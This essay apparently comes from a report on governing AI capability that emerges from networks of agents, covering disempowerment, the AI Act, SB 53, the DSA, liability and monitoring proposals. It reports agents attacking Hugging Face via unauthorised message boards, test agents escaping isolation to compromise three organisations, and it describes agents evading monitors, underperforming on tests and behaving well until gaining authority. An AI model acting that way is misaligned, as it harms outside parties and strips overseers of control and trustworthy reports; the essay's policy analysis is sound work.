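Critics object that a well-behaved company could automate as fast as its rivals and still use its profits as its shareholders wished, including to protect the oxygen they need. This is a good objection if owners can tell what their companies are doing and make them stop. In Critch's story they can't, because even the board can't tell what the software's real objectives are. The story therefore depends on either software with bad aims or owners who have lost control of it, although it doesn't require the whole economy to be an agent.

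*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a loss of control might begin. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has made up around 60% of it for more than a century. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence as customers. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies, so they would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. The companies could then use their money to shape laws and public opinion in their favour.

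People might not notice at first, because they could get richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and 60 go to people. If it grows to 2,000 units and people's share falls from 60% to 5%, they receive 100 units, which makes them two-thirds richer even though they direct much less of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. If such competition tripled the prices people pay, their 100 units would buy what 33 bought before, less than the 60 they started with.

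No single event marks the point of no return in this account, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs. Taxes and payments to every citizen could provide part of this protection, and people who own shares would also benefit from the growth.

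Critics doubt that the process would run to its end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume that technology advances without interruption while people steadily lose influence. A slow decline would also give voters years to object. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't, and that the money made from AI will work against political resistance. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether voters act while they still have economic power to back up their votes.

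Some critics also note that people already live among firms and states far more capable than any individual, and that most are much better off than their Stone Age ancestors. This is weak reassurance, because those firms and states needed human workers. The stable share of income that goes to workers is weak reassurance too, because it comes from a century in which each new machine left people plenty of other work to do.

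## Do existing laws reach capability that sits in a collective?

Lawmakers have governed firms and markets for centuries without settling whether they are agents. Much of that law would also apply to a firm staffed by AI agents, and governments have recently added rules specifically for AI. Whether a rule covers a group of AI systems depends mostly on what triggers it, which can be a single model, the company that develops it, a service with many users, or an organisation's conduct.

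### Rules on a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

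A compute threshold like this is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the figure before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it applies to each model separately. Suppose twenty connected models, one of them the orchestrator, each took 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. Together they took 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold, but none of them reaches it, even if a single company trained them all. Adding the figures together would not solve the problem, because models with the same gaps add little to each other's capability.

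Other parts of the Act might apply to some of the twenty models, but each requires officials to pick out one model or one product. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as how independently it works, which tools it can use and how many businesses use it. It might therefore designate the orchestrator if the other nineteen models count as the orchestrator's tools. The Act also counts computation that developers use to generate training data, so if the other nineteen wrote training text for a model, the computation they used could count toward that model's total. And if a company sells the whole network as a product for choosing job applicants or approving loans, the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to it regardless of computation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

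The threshold also leaves out the computation that agents use while working. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens. If their model used 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token, with two operations per parameter, writing them took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the threshold. Reading each other's messages must have taken more, but a group can do a great deal with much less computation than a large training run.

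Better algorithms weaken the threshold further. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers need only a tenth as much after about two years. Each of the twenty models could then be as capable as a model that crossed the threshold two years earlier. The Commission can lower the threshold, but it would then also cover many models that pose no unusual danger.

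### Rules on a company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on AI developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was later amended to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

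Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A rule that applied only to released products might not have covered the attack.

These laws can apply without proof that a model had a guilty mind. Both refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, as Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law*.

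Other definitions fit collectives less well. Under SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If agents cheated ten million people out of $200 each over a year, the loss would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were ten million separate incidents. Losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured, although a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count. The law applies only to companies that have trained at least one model above the compute limit, so a company that ran twenty smaller models together would not be covered, however much it earned.

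Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the trigger for regulation should be a feature of the developer, such as spending a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. This would cover all of one company's models and whatever it built by connecting them. It would also suit dangers that come from how a company works, such as weak security or managers who ignore warnings, and it would spare a university that trained one large model cheaply. But a small company can build something dangerous too, and this will get easier as computing gets cheaper. A spending test also fails, like a compute test, if the twenty models belong to twenty companies of modest size.

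Some companies have accepted more oversight than these laws require. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

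Embedded assessors can look at how a company's agents behave together, which is hard for someone who tests one model from outside. They would have been more likely to discover the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using for two months before the July attack. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these assessors rely on the companies' consent. METR's October report on Anthropic shows how much this can limit what the public learns, because most of its most informative evidence was redacted. An assessor inside one company also can't easily see how its customers' agents interact with agents from elsewhere. The major AI companies have also signed a White House agreement on responsible development, but KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) points out that it isn't binding.

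### Rules on a service

Of these laws, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to governing capability whether or not there is an agent behind it. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their owners must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the service and its algorithms, including risks to elections, public security, children and users' health. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* lists further duties, such as paying for a yearly outside audit and giving approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

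Rules of this kind suit harms spread too thinly for any one user to notice. Suppose a search engine with 45 million users gives one in a thousand the wrong date for an election. Each of those 45,000 people sees a single mistake, but all of them may miss the vote. The owner has to look for such a pattern even though the ranking program has no political aims.

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, the Commission judged the service by what it does, not by what OpenAI calls it, so owners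 of other assistants that search the web should expect the same treatment once they have enough users.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. But an assistant that never searched the web would not meet the definition of a search engine, even if it were far more capable than one that did. The DSA also does not cover agents that a company is only testing.

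The Commission has used the law to punish failures of this kind. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists three fines: €120 million for the social network X in December 2025, €200 million for the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for its competitor AliExpress in July. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, AliExpress had not realistically compared its number of moderators with their workload, and had overlooked how its own recommendations and advertising promoted illegal goods. It also relied on a single measure that didn't show whether banned products were reappearing. The Commission didn't need to show that the recommendation software intended to sell illegal goods.

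In December 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta had named these ads as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, while the risk stayed much the same. Meta rejects the finding. It says that in 2025 it took down over 159 million fraudulent advertisements, and that it caught 92% of these without waiting for a user to complain. The number of removals is hard to interpret because it would rise if Meta caught a larger share of scams or if scammers posted more of them.

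Enforcement is slow. The Commission has supervised large platforms since 2023 and made 20 preliminary findings, but has fined only those three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission says that its decisions have to stand up in court and that it would rather improve services than impose fines. This careful approach can work against a marketplace that sells fake handbags for years, but it would be much less useful against a group of agents that forms and breaks into another company within a week.

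### Rules on organisations

Lawmakers made firms easier to govern by treating each as a legal person, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes several theories of what a legal person is. It might be shorthand for people who have agreed to act together, something the state creates, or something with a reality of its own. Courts have dealt with legal persons without choosing between these theories. A river in New Zealand and temples in India are legal persons too, so a legal person needs neither a mind nor much capability.

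A state could make a group of AI agents a legal person, but Chesterman argues against doing so for now. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, even though the car owns nothing. Owners sometimes misuse companies in a similar way, and courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay. Chesterman would rather keep responsibility with people and firms by requiring them to supervise their systems and to have enough money to pay for harm the systems might cause. Courts already treat a deal made by a trading program as its user's deal.

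Company directors also have a duty to supervise. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the board learns of serious risks. After contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, a shareholder sued the company's directors, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019. The directors of an AI company could face a similar claim if they had no way to learn that its agents were out of control. But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so it protects outsiders only when harming them would also hurt the company.

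Competition law may not reach a network of agents, even though it deals with separate firms that act together and so may look like the best fit. In both the EU and the United States, rules against cartels generally require an agreement or some other coordination between the firms. The German petrol stations whose programs seem to have learned separately to keep prices high may therefore have done nothing illegal. Authorities have a stronger case when rivals share information through the same program. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 because its software used landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors, and RealPage agreed to settle in 2025.

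When one company controls all the parts, regulators can treat them as a unit. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), a decision under a separate law on digital markets, applies to Google's parent company Alphabet and every legal entity it controls. The decision found that Google Search unfairly favoured Google's own services. Khaleej Times' *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* (2026) reports that Google was fined €460 million and then changed its European results pages, though it complained that this made them worse. So regulators can change how a search engine works by pressuring its owner.

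Kolt calls the law's record of governing corporations and governments "mixed". Many legal rules assume a human being, and courts have struggled to define a guilty mind in an organisation or the care a reasonable corporation would take. Corporations have also used their legal standing to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Kolt warns that AI agents with broad legal rights could do the same, and that billions of them could make rapid decisions that are each harmless and lawful but destructive together.

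Punishment is harder to transfer from firms to AI agents. A fine deters a firm because its owners want to keep their money, but nobody knows whether the threat of deletion would deter an AI agent. Developers also have little reason to build in penalties that would cost them business. Kolt therefore considers whether developers could design agents that treat the law as binding even when nobody would catch them breaking it. Such agents would be valuable, but they are hard to distinguish from agents that have merely learned to obey the law during tests. They also wouldn't help with harm that thousands of agents cause together without any of them breaking the law.

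### Who answers for 700 agents?

In November 2026, California sued over the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI organisations as defendants and allows for up to 100 others. It calls the incident "OpenAI's attack", so the state treats the agents' actions as the company's. This approach does not depend on whether the agents formed a group agent.

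The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed". The state argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Both claims can be true. A farmer who leaves a broken fence unrepaired can be responsible for a crash caused by his cattle, even though he didn't direct them onto the road.

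California based its claims on older, broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends heavily on how a court counts the acts of a group. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation per defendant for each of the 700 agents in the July attack, the total would be $3.5 million, about what a large run of agents can cost. Counting every customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled could make the total far larger.

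The other remedies could matter more. The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims, so the case doesn't establish that OpenAI is liable, but it shows that a state can find somebody to sue without new laws on AI agents. States can also try to hold individuals liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced an earlier suit over harm from ChatGPT that named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

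### A network with many owners

California had an obvious defendant because one company had built the models, started the agents and run the tests. Suppose instead that the twenty connected models belong to twenty companies in several countries. Thousands of businesses run agents on them, and the agents find and pay each other through open standards. Together the agents could disrupt a country's hospital computers, though none could alone. No company sells this joint ability, and nobody has measured it.

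| Rule | Trigger | Would it reach this network? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's systemic-risk duties | One model above 10^25 operations, or one the Commission designates | Only a model that the Commission singles out |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A large company with a model above 10^26 operations | No |
| Digital Services Act | A platform or search engine with 45 million EU users | Only a member that is such a service |
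| Cartel rules | Coordination between firms that harms competition | Probably not, since disrupting hospitals isn't a cartel |
| Liability | Harm that a victim can trace to somebody's fault or product | Perhaps, after the harm |

Anyone who deliberately used the network to attack a hospital would be committing an ordinary crime. The law is harder to apply if agents with harmless tasks accidentally overload the hospital's systems together. New EU rules on product liability, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. But the victim must still show that a product was defective, and every agent may have worked as its developer intended.

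Courts have sometimes let people sue without tracing the harm to one firm. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed Judith Sindell to sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she couldn't tell which of them had made the pills. Each company's share of the damages could depend on its share of the market. This worked because the pills were interchangeable, but in the network, one company's agent may have sent a thousand requests and another's only one, while a third introduced the two. A court could perhaps divide the damages among the companies afterwards, but none of the twenty had a duty to find out beforehand what their models could do together.

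## How could unplanned capability be noticed and governed?

If none of the twenty companies has to find out what its models can do together, somebody else would have to notice new capabilities. A developer that has just trained a model knows there is something new to test, but nobody gets that reminder when a network gains a member or a better orchestrator.

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, suggest several signs to look for. The clearest is that groups of agents routinely solve tasks that none of their members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general ability. Another is that new combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability. If 3 of every 200 new combinations could do something new in January and 20 could in June, the network would be gaining abilities faster, even if no single agent had changed. A third sign is that some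 agents exchange a great deal of information and stay together from one job to the next. The researchers call such a group an "intelligence core".

Contact between agents is the easiest of these to watch, because software can count messages without interpreting them, but it is the weakest evidence. A company's payroll, tax and banking agents might exchange many messages over a long period and do nothing except pay wages. Counting messages works best when observers know which contacts to expect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so even one message between them would have been a warning. Agents are also hard to track, because people delete, copy and restart them, and some agents create their own helpers.

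A patchwork AGI might have no clear date of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to track how fast groups of AI systems are improving, as well as whether they have passed a set threshold.

### A test on 100 tasks

A fairly simple experiment could check whether a group can do what its members can't. Testers would choose 100 tasks, ten from each of ten fields such as law, chemistry and programming. Each agent would try every task alone with a budget of, say, $50 a task, and the whole group would then get the same $50. Without equal budgets, a group might win just by making twenty times as many attempts. Kim, Gu and colleagues matched computation in a similar way in their experiments, but average scores like theirs can hide an important difference. Suppose the results were these:

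| Who solves the task | Tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The best all-round agent, alone | 55 |
| At least one member, alone | 75 |
| The group | 82 |
| The group, when no member can do it alone | 12 |

At least one member could already do each of 70 of the 82 tasks that the group solved. On those, the group may have beaten the best all-round agent just by sending each task to the right specialist. That still matters, because a network could become general in this way while every member stayed narrow. The other 12 tasks are evidence that the group has an ability no member has.

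Testers would have to rule out luck. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so ten failures don't show that it can't do the task. Twenty failures in a row are better evidence, since the same agent would fail that many times only about 1% of the time.

The result would be convincing if a group reliably solved at least ten tasks that no member could solve alone, spread over most of the ten fields, and did so again with fresh tasks. If all the new successes were in finance, the group would be good at financial analysis but would not be a patchwork AGI. A patchwork AGI would also need to do about as well as people across the whole set of tasks.

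The test would miss a great deal because it covers only groups that somebody puts together, and 1,000 agents can form more than 8 trillion groups of five. The July group formed on its own through an unauthorised message board, so testing the arrangement OpenAI intended would have missed it. The test also cannot find an ability that nobody thought to list. Equal budgets hide the advantage of speed, which was most of what the group added on the Navier–Stokes problem, so testers should also run a version with equal time. Agents might also do badly on purpose if they expected a high score to lead to restrictions.

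### Four layers of defence

Because any single safeguard can fail, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards: the design of the markets where agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and external regulation.

One proposed market rule would make an agent leave a deposit before it takes on risky work. The agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. The deposit has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. Suppose an agent can gain $500 by cheating and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, in which case it gains nothing. Cheating then gains it $450 on average before counting the deposit, so the deposit must be more than $4,500 for the agent to lose money on average.

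One requirement for individual agents is that authorised people can stop them. In a network, the order to stop an agent must also reach any others to which that agent has passed work. If an agent takes on three helpers and each of those takes on three more, switching off only the first agent leaves twelve running. Stopping agents is also a political problem. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the British government rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch" for AI models, and argues that one would work only if countries agreed on when to use it. A group of safe agents can still be unsafe, which is why having a safety lead helped Srinivasan and colleagues' teams.

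Agents can easily evade monitoring if they know the rules. If the network slows down any agent that sends more than 1,000 messages a minute, a capable agent will send 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to keep the triggers secret and keep changing them.

Regulation could include compulsory insurance. Insurers would charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without proper controls, keeping those agents out of the market. This should work quite well for common accidents, such as an agent ordering a thousand chairs instead of ten, because insurers can learn from past claims. They would have no past claims to learn from for a network that suddenly becomes generally intelligent, so insurance would probably help less there.

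The layers add up to a strong defence only if they fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each layer misses one dangerous group in five and the failures are independent, only 0.16% of dangerous groups get past all four. But all four layers may rely on the same register of which agent belongs to whom. If 5% of dangerous groups can get around the register, and therefore every layer, the share that escapes detection rises to more than 5%, over thirty times as high.

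Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that courts, auditors and legislatures can act as separate checks on an institution because each can understand roughly what the institution is doing. If an AI system is far more capable than all its overseers, these checks weaken together. Rost is writing about a superintelligence that people have given some authority to govern, so the argument applies to networks of agents only by analogy. It suggests that the four layers will work best while the networks are still fairly weak.

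### Walls around a market

Much of this depends on keeping agents inside a market with rules. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. Such an economy can be deliberate or accidental, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less open. Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading for one that is accidental and very open, meaning that AI agents would take part in the ordinary economy. In that case, a crash among the agents, like the Flash Crash of 2010, could spread to everyone else.

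Sealing AI agents off completely would prevent them from causing harm outside, but it would also make them useless for real work. Suppose a hospital's agents buy supplies from other companies' agents. In a sealed market, they could practise with simulated orders without putting patients at risk, but the hospital would receive no supplies. Any channel that lets the agents place real orders could also let them take harmful actions.

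A compromise is to let small orders through and have people approve large ones. This works until there are too many large orders to check. If agents place 10,000 an hour and each takes a minute, the hospital needs about 167 people checking all the time. Agents could also trade in their own currency, with limits on how much they can exchange for ordinary money. A crash would then destroy mostly agent money, although people who had counted on exchanging it would still lose out.

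No single company can decide how open the whole economy is. If nine supermarkets isolate their agents and a tenth connects its agents to every supplier, the tenth may get better prices, and the others will be tempted to follow.

Isolation can also fail through ordinary mistakes. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had reached the internet from tests that should have been cut off from it, and had compromised the systems of three organisations. The cause seems to have been a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. If two companies can't reliably isolate one test, isolating a market with thousands of participants will be much harder.

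### Agents on probation

Danzig, who classes bureaucracies and markets as artificial intelligences, thinks bureaucracies have already partly solved the problem of controlling workers whose minds nobody can inspect. Engineers usually test a machine thoroughly before use and then check mainly for wear. Danzig argues that this isn't enough for machines that keep learning and meet situations no tester foresaw. He would supervise them more like junior officials, who pass exams but gain most of their authority through probation, audits and promotion, and can lose it again.

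An agent that handles refunds might start with a limit of $50 and have a person review every decision. After a good month, the limit could rise to $500, and the person could review only one decision in twenty. If an audit found problems, the limit would go back down.

Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 decisions. A test of 100 cases has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while 10,000 decisions in actual use would include about ten such mistakes. Limits on the agent's authority would keep the harm from these mistakes small.

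The comparison with officials is imperfect. A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so the agent's good record may belong to a different system. Promoting one agent may also mean promoting 10,000 copies, which could all make the same mistake. And like some officials, an agent might behave well only until it gains authority.

Danzig's proposal would also suit groups, if the whole group were put on probation. The group would go back to small jobs whenever it got a new orchestrator or a new set of tools, even if each member had an excellent record. Somebody would then at least have to look at what the group could do.

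### Banning what nobody sets out to build

Probation assumes that people want more capable systems as long as someone supervises them, but some people want to forbid the most capable ones. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Rost gives a later figure of more than 133,000.

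The statement was a response to the many leading AI companies with "the stated goal of building superintelligence". A prohibition would clearly apply to them, but much research has no such goal. One team makes chips more efficient, another builds an orchestrator for insurance claims, and a third writes a standard that lets agents pay each other. Even if their combined work produced a superintelligent network, none of them would have been trying to develop one.

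The statement is a single sentence and doesn't specify what should happen in this case. If it forbids only aiming for a result, it doesn't apply to these teams, but if it forbids the result itself, it gives them little guidance because nobody knows beforehand which piece of work will complete the network.

Lawmakers have since had to be more specific. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Developing one on purpose, recklessly risking its development or helping others to do so would be a crime. Individuals could go to prison for life.

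Only the draft's rule on recklessness could reach unplanned capability. It presumes a substantial risk if someone's work is linked to a real improvement in any of four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The insurance team could therefore face prosecution if its orchestrator made agents much better at hacking. A court would still have to find that the team had taken a risk that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have avoided. If the team couldn't have foreseen how others would use the orchestrator, it would probably escape conviction.

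ControlAI intends to cover groups of AI systems. Its head, Andrea Miotti, describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The draft's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include swarms, since it covers any system that adapts in ways its developers didn't fully specify. But if a swarm had many owners, it would be hard to say who had developed it.

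*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American proposal by Sanders and Casar, would apply regardless of the builder's aims. It would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition is closer to AGI than to ASI. It might cover a product already on sale, since Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

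Neither bill is likely to become law soon. More than 70 British lawmakers asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for its second reading in November, and bills of this kind rarely pass. The American bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

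### Where to apply control

The bills combine several points at which a government could step in.

| What officials look at | When they can act | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Before work starts | Capability that nobody aimed at |
| Inputs, such as computing power | Before or during training | Existing models that someone connects later |
| Measured capability | Once there is something to test | Groups that nobody tests |
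| Deployment | Before release | Systems used internally, and combinations that customers make |

A law that depends on a developer's intent to build superintelligence is poorly suited to unplanned capability, but a law can also forbid a more immediate aim, such as automating AI research. ControlAI's draft law would ban this automation when AI systems help to set the direction of the research and no person has approved each main stage in advance. A company could break this rule without intending to build superintelligence. The rule would also affect leading laboratories, whose AI agents already do some of their research, but they could comply by having people approve each stage.

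The most detailed plan for controlling inputs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

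Better training methods would make these limits less effective over time, as they do the AI Act's threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then in a little over four years an ability that now requires a forbidden training run would require only a run that needs no approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on such methods too.

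Even this strict treaty leaves a gap for networks, because it lets people keep using existing models and connecting them takes no new training. Scher and colleagues accept that once a trained model could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would be more intrusive. Chip monitoring might still help a little, because running 10,000 agents takes a lot of hardware.

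A weak form of control at deployment already exists. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for developers to share advanced models with the government before release. The American bill would go further and require federal approval. But officials who had approved twenty models separately would know little about what the 190 possible pairs, or larger groups, could do together.

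Measuring capability suits unplanned groups best because the result doesn't depend on what anyone intended. Nobody can test every group, but inputs such as the number of agents could be used to help decide which ones to test. For example, a regulator could require the 100-task test from any company that runs more than 1,000 agents that can message each other. If a network had many owners, someone would still need to count its agents, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have an identity tied to a legal owner.

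### Too early or too late

Timing is a problem for all of these rules. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910, cities could have planned for fewer cars, but few people could have predicted the traffic deaths.

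Danzig describes a similar pattern in the history of markets. New technologies attract little regulation because society doesn't yet depend on them, and strict rules tend to follow a disaster. For example, the United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the 1929 stock market crash. Danzig compares technology to a fence, which people can build quickly, and regulation to a garden, which needs time to grow. Armies and civil services had centuries to work out how to supervise their members.

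AI leaves lawmakers much less time to respond. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years, and passing a law could easily take that long.

Scher and colleagues would accept the drawbacks of acting too early. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that preventing a model from being trained is much easier than controlling everything people do with it afterwards. This argument is strong if the danger is extinction, but weaker if the danger is a temporary crash in the price of a product such as bandages.

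Danzig's probation avoids some of the dilemma because it keeps a system easy to restrict and delays deciding how much to trust it until there is evidence. Governments could similarly agree in advance what a test result would trigger. A law passed in 2027 could, for instance, require any network that solves ten tasks that none of its members could solve alone to stop adding agents until an outside team has examined it. Lawmakers wouldn't need to know when a network would reach that point, and companies would have less chance to argue afterwards that their network had become too important to stop.

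### What could go wrong with the remedies

Monitoring whole networks of agents could harm people more than the networks themselves do. Even if officials recorded only which agents contact each other, without reading the messages, the records would show whose assistant had contacted a cancer clinic. Whoever runs the register of agents could also use it to shut out competitors or critics. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even a patchwork AGI, could take over the central controls and use them as a weapon.

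Scher and colleagues answer the same objection to their treaty by arguing that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and control shared between countries. Their comparison is persuasive when a company is racing to build a superintelligence, but less so for unplanned capability, where there may be no such group of people and the surveillance would fall on thousands of ordinary businesses. For those businesses, several independent monitors, each with part of the data, would be safer than a single central one.

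Agents and their owners can also game a market. If careful checking raises an agent's price from $1.00 to $1.20, buyers who can't see the difference will choose a careless agent that charges $1.00. An owner could also create 1,000 agents that give each other good reviews, much as websites exchanged links to climb Google's ranking. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that buyers pay extra for and identities that are hard to fake. They admit this remains difficult, partly because it isn't always possible to estimate the risk of a complex task beforehand. Google's long contest with spammers suggests that such measures can keep a market usable but need constant updating.

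Broad rules could also stop harmless work. Scher and colleagues expect their research ban to affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. ControlAI's draft would require the government to explain every six months why its precautions were no stricter than the danger required. These limits make sense for research on powerful models, but they would be harder to draw for unplanned capability, since almost any improvement in software might make a network more capable. This is a good reason to regulate large networks in operation and leave the research behind their parts mostly alone.

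The most capable AI systems come from a few well-known laboratories that governments could watch directly, so for now a regulator with ten inspectors should send most of them there. The inspectors would have to examine how a laboratory's agents behave together as well as test each model, because the largest unplanned group of agents so far formed inside one of these laboratories. Networks outside the laboratories will matter more as capable models become cheap enough for thousands of companies to run.
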